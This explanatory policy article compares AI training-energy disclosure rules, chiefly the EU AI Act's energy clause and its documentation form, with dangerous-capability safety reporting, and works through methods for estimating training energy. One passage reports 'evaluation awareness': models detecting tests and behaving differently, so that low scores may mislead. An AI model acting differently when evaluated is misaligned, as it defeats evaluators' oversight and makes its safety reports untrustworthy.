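# Mandatory energy disclosure for AI training as a model for safety reporting

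## Energy reports, capability reports and the case for comparing them

Mandatory energy disclosure for artificial intelligence refers to laws and bills that require AI developers, or the operators of the data centres they use, to report how much electricity they consume and the resulting emissions. Newer laws require developers to report what they find when they test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Both kinds of law require companies to give specified information to a regulator, to customers or to the public. Some of the energy rules already have a compliance record, which makes them an obvious place to look for lessons about safety reporting. However, energy rules rely in large part on electricity meters, and no comparable instrument exists for measuring a model's capabilities.

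### What training is and why it takes so much power

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, computers feed the model pieces of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and change the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this across trillions of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, says that if everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, they would need about 400 million years to match the training compute of a leading model, which is roughly 10^26 operations.

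Developers train models in a reasonable time by running hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at once, each capable of trillions of calculations per second and drawing power throughout. The final training run for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Epoch AI finds that companies use many times as much compute on experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models as on final training runs, so a figure for the final run can miss most of the computing behind a product.

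According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power needed to train a leading model was doubling every year as of 2025. Hardware efficiency was improving by roughly 40 per cent a year, too slowly to stop that growth. Epoch AI and the power-industry research body EPRI expect the largest single training runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, enough for millions of American homes.

A developer's report can be as short as one number. Meta stated that training its Llama 3 family of models emitted 11,390 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, and Google reported 1,248 tons for its Gemma models. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) cites the two figures together, and any reader can see that Meta's is about nine times Google's.

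### What a capability report looks like

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. Testers might ask the model questions that a virologist would struggle with, have it try to break into a practice computer network, or see whether novices get further with its help than without. Many developers tie such tests to thresholds set in advance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes these thresholds as levels at which a capability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. A safety report is the developer's account of its evaluations, risk assessment and safeguards.

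*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the work of an expert group advising the state, quotes a typical capability finding from Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google wrote that the model had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks and that revisions within a few months might reach the critical level, at which a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. To reach that finding, Google had to choose the tests, decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities and set the alert threshold. A reader who sees only the finding cannot tell whether another company's model, assessed with that company's own tests, is more or less dangerous.

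### Targeted transparency and the six steps

The most useful general account of why disclosure rules succeed or fail is *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen policies ranging from nutrition labels to corporate accounts. Fung, Graham and Weil use the term "targeted transparency" for policies that require companies or other organisations to give a broad audience standardised, comparable facts about particular products or practices in order to achieve a public purpose. Buyers, investors or neighbours should notice the facts and choose differently, and the company should notice the changed choices and improve what it does. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) named this chain the "action cycle". They argued that it works only when the information fits into decisions people already make, and that a rule can change behaviour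 without advancing its purpose.

Their best example is Los Angeles County, which has required restaurants since 1997 to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, where diners see it when choosing where to eat. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell. American states that tried to make hospitals disclose medical errors achieved much less, although the errors were killing an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year. Telling an error from an ordinary bad outcome can take a long investigation and expert judgement, and patients rarely choose a hospital from a report card. Errors also usually happen with few people present, so hardly anyone can catch a hospital that doesn't report them.

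Any disclosure rule has to get six things right:

1. **Who is covered.** Legislators almost always fight over this. American nutrition labelling exempted fast-food outlets and full-service restaurants, where people spent about half their food budgets.
2. **What is measured,** in which unit, how accurately and how often.
3. **Who reports to whom.** Most companies report on themselves, though in Los Angeles a county inspector produces the grade.
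4. **Who checks.** Where a company generates its own figures, someone else needs the means to catch a wrong one.
5. **Who may see the result:** the regulator alone, a circle of approved experts, or everybody.
6. **What follows from silence or falsehood.** A company weighs the cost of honest reporting against the penalty and the odds of getting caught. American campaign finance law carried up to five years in prison for wilful breaches, while the rule on notice of plant closures carried back pay and fines of up to $500 a day.

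The list adapts five design features from *Full Disclosure*: purpose, disclosers, scope, format and enforcement. It separates the check from the penalty and adds access, because much of the argument over AI reporting concerns secrecy and verification. These six steps are the standard for assessing every law and bill discussed below.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has already applied the theory to AI. It examines rules that require developers to describe their training data and finds problems at several of these steps. Some rules require information too general to serve their stated aim. For instance, a high-level summary of datasets does not let individuals verify what happened to their personal data. Outsiders also have little means of checking, since questioning a finished model cannot reveal whether the people in its training data gave consent.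 Finally, disclosure may not change how developers behave.

### The case for the comparison

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI energy rules and reports on dangerous capabilities. The closest work compares AI risk with corporate climate reporting in general. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) traces how climate reporting developed. Companies first volunteered figures in inconsistent formats, which outside researchers collected and compared. A task force issued common recommendations in 2017, and mandates followed. The paper cites research showing that listed companies in the United Kingdom cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers after the government required emissions figures in annual reports.

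Saeri and colleagues think AI risk reporting is at the start of the path that climate reporting took. They coded public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Of the top 100, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, and almost none of the 200 acknowledged dangerous capabilities. The sample leaves out several leading developers because they are not listed on a stock exchange. A more basic worry is that climate reporting had tons of carbon dioxide to standardise, whereas Saeri and colleagues could only count whether a company mentioned a risk. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* treats climate reporting as a warning, because its frameworks drifted beyond their financial purpose and overlapping initiatives confused the investors they were supposed to inform.

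Energy disclosure is more closely connected to safety reporting than general climate reporting is. The same training run uses the electricity and produces the model that testers examine, so the same company can be required to report on both. Training compute drives energy use and also triggers safety duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to give the government the results of safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). A single annex of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document both training compute and known or estimated energy consumption, according to *VERA* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking AI deployments against the Act.

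Companies have objected to both energy and capability reporting on much the same grounds of commercial confidentiality. On energy, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) reported in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed that the EU treat all information on individual data centres as commercially confidential, and that the European Commission adopted the wording almost unchanged. On safety, Hattingh (2025) found in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that four state bills would each let a developer redact whatever it considered necessary to protect its trade secrets, with no process for contesting the redaction. The legal definition of a trade secret is broad enough that merely having achieved a capability could count as one.

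Voluntary safety reporting may also fade, as energy reporting did. Luccioni and colleagues found that direct disclosure of energy or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10 per cent of that year's notable models, then dropped as the field became more commercial. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), an advocacy group, expected similar pressure on safety reports. A more capable model earns more, so a delay for the sake of transparency costs more, and admitting to a hazardous capability does more harm to the company's reputation.

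Energy reporting also has a track record. EU data centre operators have had a duty to report since a 2023 revision of the Energy Efficiency Directive, which is long enough to count how many complied. But *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article based on case studies, concludes that such rules often fail to change behaviour, and that the promising ones work through legal consequences rather than persuasion or market pressure.

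The California report draws a different precedent from the energy industry. From the 1960s to the 1980s oil companies modelled global warming, and ExxonMobil's projections proved 63 to 83 per cent accurate, but the industry publicly stressed uncertainty. The report concludes that governments should trust industry expertise but have third parties verify the claims. It states that it is not suggesting AI companies share the oil companies' motives. This precedent is arguably closer to capability reporting than any electricity figure is, because the companies held back a research finding about future harm.

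### The case against it

Energy use is measured in standard units, and two engineers reading the same meter will get the same number, but energy reporting still leaves room for choice. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) notes that some published estimates rest on measured power and others on operation counts and hardware specifications, and that the results can differ substantially for the same model. Emissions also depend on the electricity grid. Training the language model BLOOM took about a third of the energy of training OpenAI's GPT-3 (433 megawatt-hours against 1,287), yet by published estimates it caused less than a twentieth of the emissions. Legislators can settle these differences in advance by prescribing how energy and emissions are measured and what the report must include.

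Prescribing a measurement method in law works less well for capabilities than for energy. Results depend on which tasks the testers pick, what tools and how much time they allow, and how good they are at drawing out what the model can do. The California report called evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc" in 2025 and found no common standard for measuring how far AI adds to human abilities. It also noted that models can often detect when they are being tested, known as evaluation awareness. A low score may therefore mean that the model is harmless, the test was weak, or the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

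*Full Disclosure* gives reasons to take this seriously. Fung and colleagues name six conditions under which targeted transparency works best, including agreement on how to measure improvement. Capability results are more like medical errors than restaurant grades in this respect, because there is less agreement on how to measure them. Another condition is that society can accept uneven results. The US Congress banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it and leaving the choice to drivers, because labels would have left some children breathing lead. A model that helps someone make a pathogen raises the same problem, since most of the people harmed would have had no part in choosing the model.

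The case for energy disclosure has its own weakness under this scheme, because the authors see global warming as the overuse of a common good rather than a shortage of information. They think tradable pollution allowances suit it better than disclosure. Dangerous capabilities do involve a shortage of information, because the developer may hold the only test results.

Publishing those results can do harm. A full account of how testers got a model to assist with a weapon would help others do the same, whereas an energy figure mostly exposes a company to its competitors and critics. Kolt and colleagues, who draw on precedents from healthcare, finance and aviation, would therefore restrict who receives each type of information. Only governments would receive details of training. Information about risk assessments, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers,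 provided those developers report in turn.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and proposes outside auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information, on the ground that many safety details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* keeps a public version that flags any redaction of information important to the level of risk. Under arrangements like these, the diner at the restaurant door has almost no role in the action cycle. An official or an auditor uses the report instead, and it changes nothing unless that person understands it and someone has the legal power to act.

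## How the energy of a training run is measured and what companies publish

A developer can determine the energy used in a training run in three ways: read a meter, count the hours the chips ran, or calculate how much electricity the chips need to perform the run's operations. Only a meter measures the energy directly, so an auditor would first ask which method the developer used. Meta started from a count of chip-hours to estimate that training its Llama models emitted 11,390 tons of CO2 equivalent. Outsiders usually have to estimate the energy used to train a closed model.

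### Reading a meter

The measured energy use of a training run depends on where the measurement is taken. Programs such as CodeCarbon and CarbonTracker record the power that a server's processors draw while a model trains. A meter where electricity enters the building also counts the energy used by cooling and power conversion. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means that overheads add 20 per cent to the computing equipment's energy use.

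Published figures for the same training run can differ because some include the building's overhead and others don't. Figures for training BLOOM include 433 megawatt-hours and, in a table by Luccioni and colleagues, 520. The second is 1.2 times the first, which is what adding overhead at a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 would produce.

The building's meter can also overstate the energy used by a training run, because a data centre may run many models for thousands of customers and someone has to divide up the total. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting method for companies that buy AI services, notes that some providers do not separate AI computing from the rest of their cloud business. A meter at the grid connection can also understate energy use, because it misses power generated on site. Roughly 30 per cent of planned data centre capacity in the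 United States is due to have its own generation, most of it from natural gas.

A developer that rents computers from a cloud company can't see the building's meter, so it depends on the data its supplier passes on. The Chinese developer MiniMax rents all its research computing this way, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Software on the rented machines can supply some of the missing data, but it has to be running during training, and it doesn't work on every machine. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, found no accessible tool that reads the energy use of the chips Google designs for itself.

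### Counting chip-hours

The second method multiplies total chip-hours by the average power per chip and by PUE. Most developers know their chip-hours because they schedule the chips or pay for them by the hour.

Meta's 2024 model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, the fact sheet that accompanies the model, lists 39.3 million hours of training on Nvidia's H100 chip for the three models in the Llama 3.1 family, and a rated power of 700 watts for the chip. Multiplying the two gives 27.5 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

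Rated power is a ceiling, and chips in training usually run below it. Epoch AI puts the average at about three quarters of the maximum. On the other hand, the chip is only one consumer of electricity in the server. When Epoch AI estimated the energy used to train Grok 4, it multiplied chip power by 2.03 to cover other hardware such as network switches, and then by a PUE of 1.2:

246 million chip-hours × 0.7 kW × ¾ × 2.03 × 1.2 ≈ 310 GWh

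Rated chip power alone would have given 172 GWh, a little over half as much. The larger figure is consistent with Ostrovsky's statement in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips. Meta says it adjusted its power figure for PUE, but the 700 watts it lists is the chip's rating. Epoch AI's factors would raise the Llama 3.1 total from 27.5 to about 50 GWh. Without a rule on what to include, two honest companies could therefore report figures for the same chip-hours that differ by almost a factor of two.

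The developer also has to decide which hours to count. Denain and Wu compared what three developers spent on the final training runs of released models with their total spending on computing for research and development. The final runs made up 9.6 per cent of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. If energy followed spending, a developer whose final runs used 100 GWh would have used about 440 to 1,040 GWh on all its research and development computing.

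Denain and Wu caution that experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, so the difference between the two is probably smaller in operations than in money. This matters less for energy, because idle chips still draw power. A law that requires developers to report only "the energy used to train the model" lets them report the final run alone.

### Estimating from training compute

The third method needs no access to the machines:

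E = C ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) × power per chip × PUE

- **E** is the energy used.
- **C** is the run's training compute.
- **Peak speed** is the number of operations per second that a chip can perform at its rated maximum.
- **Utilisation** is the share of that maximum the run achieves on average. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other.
- **Power per chip** is the average draw of one chip together with its share of the server.
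- **PUE** adds the building's overhead.

For a text model, outsiders usually estimate C, the number of operations in the training run, as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Utilisation is the hardest term for outsiders to know. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, use a related formula in which utilisation cancels out, because they assume that a chip working at 40 per cent of its peak speed also draws 40 per cent of its maximum power. They then apply a separate multiplier for restarts and communication delays. Real chips seem to save much less power when they slow down than they assume. Epoch AI's figure of three quarters of maximum power is for training runs,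 which commonly use well under half of the chips' peak speed.

### A worked example

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 operations. We can estimate the energy of a 10^26-operation run by assuming chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, 40 per cent utilisation, 1.2 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server, and a PUE of 1.2. None of these four values is a reported figure.

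Each chip then performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The run takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At 1.2 kilowatts the servers use 83 GWh, and the building's overhead brings the total to 100 GWh. Changing only the utilisation gives this range:

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93 million | 133 GWh |
| 40% | 69 million | 100 GWh |
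| 50% | 56 million | 80 GWh |

The assumptions fit the H100 generation of chips reasonably well. Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 for the H800, a variant with the same peak speed as the H100. They put the peak at about 1.5 × 10^15 in a less precise number format that some developers now use for training. Epoch AI's factors for Grok 4 imply that each chip, including its share of other hardware, draws 1.07 kilowatts on average and would draw 1.4 kilowatts at its full rating. Wang and colleagues give 1.2 to 1.7 as the typical range for PUE, so a PUE of 1.2 is at the efficient end. At 1.7, the same run would use 142 GWh.

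Meta's card also gives enough information to check utilisation. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million chip-hours. H100s running at full speed for that long could have performed about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Training required roughly 3.6 × 10^25, so utilisation was about 33 per cent. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for most training on H800s, which have slower memory and connections. They assume even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model generates answers and learns from scores. At 15 per cent utilisation, the example would use 267 GWh.

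If energy efficiency keeps improving at the 40 per cent a year that Epoch AI reports, hardware three years newer would do the same 10^26 operations with about 36 GWh. The example uses the H100 generation, which dates from 2022, so anyone applying it to a 2026 model would need to change both the peak speed and the power per chip.

A developer can still give a usable estimate of a training run's energy use. It knows its own chips, utilisation and operation count, so its estimate should be much more precise than an outsider's. The EU AI Act's call for "known or estimated" energy consumption relies on developers having this information.

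### What an energy figure gives away

The same formula runs backwards:

C = E ÷ (power per chip × PUE) × peak speed × utilisation

Someone who knows which chips a company used can calculate from a reported 100 GWh that the training run involved 0.75 to 1.25 × 10^26 operations, assuming 30 to 50 per cent utilisation. The same assumptions give 3.1 × 10^26 operations (range 2.3 to 3.9) for Grok 4, based on Epoch AI's figure of 310 GWh. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26. This comparison tests the arithmetic more than the facts, because both of Epoch AI's figures rest on the same vague public statements by xAI.

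The energy used in a training run indicates roughly how much computing went into it, which many companies keep secret. Developers therefore have some grounds for calling training energy a trade secret. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* accepts that providers have reasonable business interests in protecting figures for training energy, chip utilisation and the number of tokens a model will process over its lifetime.

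Outsiders already estimate the compute used to train closed models, but only loosely. From Anthropic's comment that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations, about ninefold. It labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". If a company published its energy use and the type of chip, competitors could narrow such a range to less than twofold, but they would learn nothing about the training data or the design of the model.

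The more serious worry concerns a developer that has found a more efficient way to train. If a strong model had an unusually low energy figure, rivals would learn that a better method exists, and Denain and Wu list merely learning that something is possible among the ways companies catch up. This is a reason to delay reporting, or to report one annual total instead of a figure for each run, but it is a weak reason to report nothing. MiniMax and Z.ai both disclosed their spending on research computing in the documents for their January 2026 stock market listings, which made Denain and Wu's analysis possible.

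The leak is useful to regulators because several safety laws apply only above a compute threshold, and an electricity record gives them a second way to check the compute a developer declares. The estimate is uncertain by nearly a factor of two, so it could reveal that a company declared a tenth of its true compute, but it couldn't settle a dispute about a run close to the threshold.

### Location-based and market-based emissions

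Companies also choose how to convert electricity use into emissions. Location-based accounting multiplies the electricity used by the average emissions rate of the grid that supplied it. Market-based accounting uses the clean energy contracts and certificates the company bought.

Meta reported location-based greenhouse gas emissions of 11,390 tons for Llama 3.1 and market-based emissions of zero. It explained that the market-based figure was zero because it matches all its electricity use with renewable energy. The power plants that served the training run burned the same fuel under either accounting method. ConductAtlas' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure* records the same pattern for Llama 4, with location-based emissions of 1,999 tons and market-based emissions of zero.

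Luccioni and colleagues want location-based figures to be mandatory because they think market-based accounting lets companies significantly under-report the emissions of their AI. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends reporting both. It favors keeping the market-based figure because that figure credits a company for buying clean power, which gives suppliers a reason to buy it. It also describes how a company could abuse that credit by assigning its clean-energy contracts to one closely watched product, bringing that product's reported emissions towards zero without buying any more clean power.

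A grid average can also mislead. xAI's data centre in Memphis appears to have run mainly on mobile gas turbines while Grok 4 was in training, so Epoch AI used the emissions factor for gas power and estimated emissions of about 150,000 tons. The simplest safeguard is to require the electricity figure in every case, so that readers can apply whichever emissions factor suits their question. They can't calculate the electricity used from a tonnage unless they also know the factor behind it.

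### How many open models report anything

In 2022 Hugging Face, the most widely used platform for sharing AI models that anyone can download, added a field for training emissions to the information that accompanies each model. Wang and colleagues found the field filled in for only 2,422 of 2,099,013 repositories. Another 126 mentioned energy or emissions in their descriptions, so fewer than 0.2 per cent disclosed any footprint. This share somewhat understates disclosure, because many repositories hold copies or compressed versions of existing models and involved no new training.

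Wang and colleagues concentrated on 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads each. Of these, 338 had an emissions figure. The team discarded 46 of the figures, about one in seven, because of wrong units, typing errors or implausible values. One model with 7 billion parameters was listed at 5,380 tons, nearly ten times the estimate for GPT-3, although its training took about 1 per cent as many operations. A text-moderation model was listed at 0.04 grams, equivalent to roughly one second of work by a single chip. Nobody had to approve these numbers before they went online. Mandatory reporting does not prevent such errors by itself, since the EU's register of data centres also contains errors.

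Only 15 of the 5,227 models had a figure for electricity use, and only five had one for the grid's emissions factor. Without either figure, readers cannot tell whether a low emissions total reflects an efficient training run, a clean grid or a reporting error.

Wang and colleagues used the 292 remaining emissions figures to test how well outsiders can estimate a model's emissions. They based each estimate on the model's compute, hardware and location, filled gaps with averages, and compared the result with the developer's figure. After they trimmed the extreme cases, the median error was 32 per cent. About 74 per cent of the estimates fell within a factor of two of the reported value and 82 per cent within a factor of three. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the estimate was 8,176 tons and Meta reported 8,930. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the estimate was 1,010 tons and Meta reported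 1,900.

This tests the figures' consistency rather than their accuracy, since many of the reported values are themselves estimates from chip-hours. Even so, an outsider with a few public facts can usually tell whether an energy figure is off by a factor of ten. Capability reports can't be checked this way, because no formula predicts a model's ability to help with a cyberattack from its size and hardware.

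Wang and colleagues estimate total emissions for all 5,227 models at about 60,000 tons, give or take 24,000, as of August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for Grok 4 alone emitted two and a half times as much, so even a careful count of open models misses a large part of the industry's emissions.

### How disclosure has changed

Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable models, open and closed, released between 2010 and early 2025. They grouped the models by whether developers reported energy or emissions directly, released enough information for an outsider to make an estimate, or did neither. From 2010 to 2018, no developer reported directly, and 17 per cent of the models came with enough information for an estimate. Disclosure improved from 2019 until direct reporting peaked in 2022, but by the first quarter of 2025 most new notable models again had no disclosure of either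 kind.

Disclosure was even rarer when models were weighted by use. Luccioni and colleagues examined traffic in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Of the 20 most used models, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came with direct figures, and three more allowed an estimate. Models with no disclosure handled 84 per cent of the tokens, and the model with direct figures handled 2 per cent. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of everyone who uses AI, but the companies behind the most popular products were among those that made no disclosure.

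News articles filled the gap with poor guesses. Luccioni and colleagues read 100 articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 said a request uses 3 watt-hours or ten times as much energy as a Google search. They traced the claim to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with OpenAI, combined with a 2009 Google blog post.

### What the companies say about their own products

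Companies have mostly published energy figures for use rather than training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly a ninth of the figure reported in newspapers. Willison (2025), who quotes Altman's figure, points out that it excludes the energy used in training. An earlier outside estimate by Epoch AI was about 0.3 watt-hours. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but an average over all queries doesn't show how much energy a particular model or a demanding task uses.

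In a more detailed study published in 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. The figure includes energy used by idle machines kept in reserve, which many other studies leave out, but not the energy used to train Gemini. A median also gives little indication of how much energy the heaviest requests use. The Sustainable AI Group found that a typical session with an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model.

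An emissions estimate that leaves out training can be much too low. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* considers a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model and finds that training accounts for 32 to 56 per cent of the resulting emissions. The range is wide because training's share depends on how many tokens the model will process before its developer retires it, a number that no developer of a leading model publishes.

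The French developer Mistral included training in its life-cycle study of Mistral Large 2, published in July 2025. It reported 20,400 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for training and 18 months of use combined. This total covers more of the model's life than Google's figure does, but readers can't tell how much of it came from training, or how much electricity training or use took.

Companies that publish no energy figures may be acting against their own interests, because their customers are left to use outside estimates in their emissions reports, and these can be much too high. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites research by Oviedo and colleagues, who found that tests outside production systems overstate the energy needed to answer requests by 4 to 20 times because they miss efficiencies that companies achieve at scale. One outside estimate for a medium-length Gemini prompt was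 1.6 to 2.2 watt-hours, about seven to nine times Google's median.

That has not yet persuaded the leading developers to compare their models' energy use publicly. Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in September 2026 that no AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. The Sustainable AI Group released its own estimates that month. It ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models and used the results to project the energy use of closed ones. It offered to replace any estimate with the developer's own measurement. The estimates cover the energy used to run models, not to train them.

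OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed less than Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, which report their emissions each year, although these company-wide totals do not isolate AI training. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026) reported in *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* that, as of 12 August 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its emissions, published a sustainability report or pledged to reach net zero. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Raimonde and Maxwell found that many investors had stopped asking about the climate. The pressure to publish came instead from a California law that was due to require emissions figures from both companies in November.

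## The energy clause in the EU AI Act

California's law covers a whole company's emissions, while the European Union's AI Act is the only law in force that requires a figure for the energy used by an individual model. The requirement, a single line in an annex, has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. More than a year later, providers still have no official method for calculating the figure, and the public has no right to see it.

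### What the Act requires

Article 53(1)(a) requires providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products) to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. *Annex XI* (2024) sets out the minimum contents, which include the compute used in training, the training time and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used.

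The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 with a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appears to have left the energy clause unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, labels passages that the package changed. This article has no such labels, and it still refers to the compute and energy entries in Annex XI by their 2024 numbering.

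The duty applies to models far smaller than the largest ones. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. On H100-generation chips at 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^23 operations would use about 100 megawatt-hours (MWh), a thousandth of what a 10^26-operation run would need. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

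Open models are the main exception. A provider doesn't have to prepare this documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters, the architecture and information on use. The exception does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Few open models are that large. For smaller open models, outsiders depend on voluntary disclosure, and developers usually disclose nothing.

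A provider that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has extra time to comply, until 2 August 2027. The Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, so a product launched in late 2026 under a new name could still qualify for the later deadline. Outsiders often can't tell whether it does, because that may depend on unpublished training details.

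Providers keep the energy figure in their own files until the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, requests it. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request it for them. Officials who receive the figure must keep it confidential. The same article requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, so EU lawmakers were willing to require publication on a commercially sensitive subject but chose not to for energy.

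The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's 2025 guide, applies that ceiling to the energy provisions. The percentage is the greater amount when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. A developer that already logs its chip-hours can estimate its energy use for almost nothing, so even a small fraction of the maximum fine would make honest reporting cheaper, provided the company thought the AI Office might ask. The power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty took effect.

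### The Model Documentation Form

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code drafted with industry, civil society and academics in 2025. Those who don't follow it have to show the Commission that they comply by some other adequate means. Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turn the list in Annex XI into a form. These are its entries on energy and compute:

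| Entry | What the provider writes | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Training energy | Measured or estimated MWh | Two significant figures |
| Energy method | How it measured or estimated the energy | About 100 words |
| Inference compute | Operations needed for a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens on stated hardware | Two significant figures |
| Training compute | Measured or estimated operations | Two significant figures for the AI Office, order of magnitude for national authorities |
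| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days by type of chip | One significant figure for the AI Office, a range of months for national authorities |

Companies that build products on the model receive none of these entries. The Code encourages providers to consider publishing parts of their documentation but sets no consequence for refusing. The AI Office must state a legal basis and a purpose for each request and may request only the items it strictly needs for its work at the time.

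Because the form lists energy, compute and chip-days together, an official can check each against the others. For example, the form's sample entries, which only illustrate how to write the numbers, include 1.0 × 10^2 MWh for training energy and 2.4 × 10^25 operations for training compute. At the efficiency assumed earlier, that many operations would take about 24,000 MWh, so a provider that submitted both numbers for a real model would have made an error of more than two hundredfold somewhere.

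Smaller discrepancies would be much harder to challenge, because the form does not define training energy. A provider could include or leave out cooling, failed runs and experiments, and the AI Office would have only the short description of the method to judge by. The Commission defines training compute more clearly. Its guidelines give two methods of calculation and principles for what to count. For example, operations used to generate artificial training data count if the data are not publicly accessible. Compute determines which models carry the Act's heavier safety duties, which may be why the Commission defined it first. Applying the same boundaries to energy would be a sensible stopgap.

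### The missing-information exemption

A provider may enter "N/A" for training energy if it can't make an estimate "due to the lack of critical information from a compute or hardware provider". It should then state what type of information it lacks.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of the European Parliament who followed the AI Act through the legislative process, objected as soon as the Code was final. He wanted the Commission to fix the problem when it assessed whether the Code was adequate (Bertuzzi, July 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission found the Code adequate, and Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. He argued that the exemption violates the binding text of the Act and makes the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 30 October 2025, *EU lawmaker files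 complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

Lagodinsky seems to have the better argument about the wording. When a provider doesn't know its energy consumption, Annex XI already provides for an estimate from computing resources. The form requires providers to report those same resources a few lines away. One of its sample entries is 2 × 10^5 days of H100 use, or 4.8 million chip-hours, which comes to about 6,100 MWh by Epoch AI's method. A developer that rents its chips can find the hours on its invoices. The exemption makes most sense for a developer whose supplier publishes no power rating for its chips, and even then the rating of a comparable chip would give a rough estimate.

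Annex XI says that a provider "may" base the figure on computing resources, which can be read as allowing this method without requiring it. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a provider that writes "N/A" takes some legal risk. But the AI Office would struggle to justify fining a company for filling in the form as instructed. Completed forms are confidential, so the public cannot tell how many providers have used the exemption.

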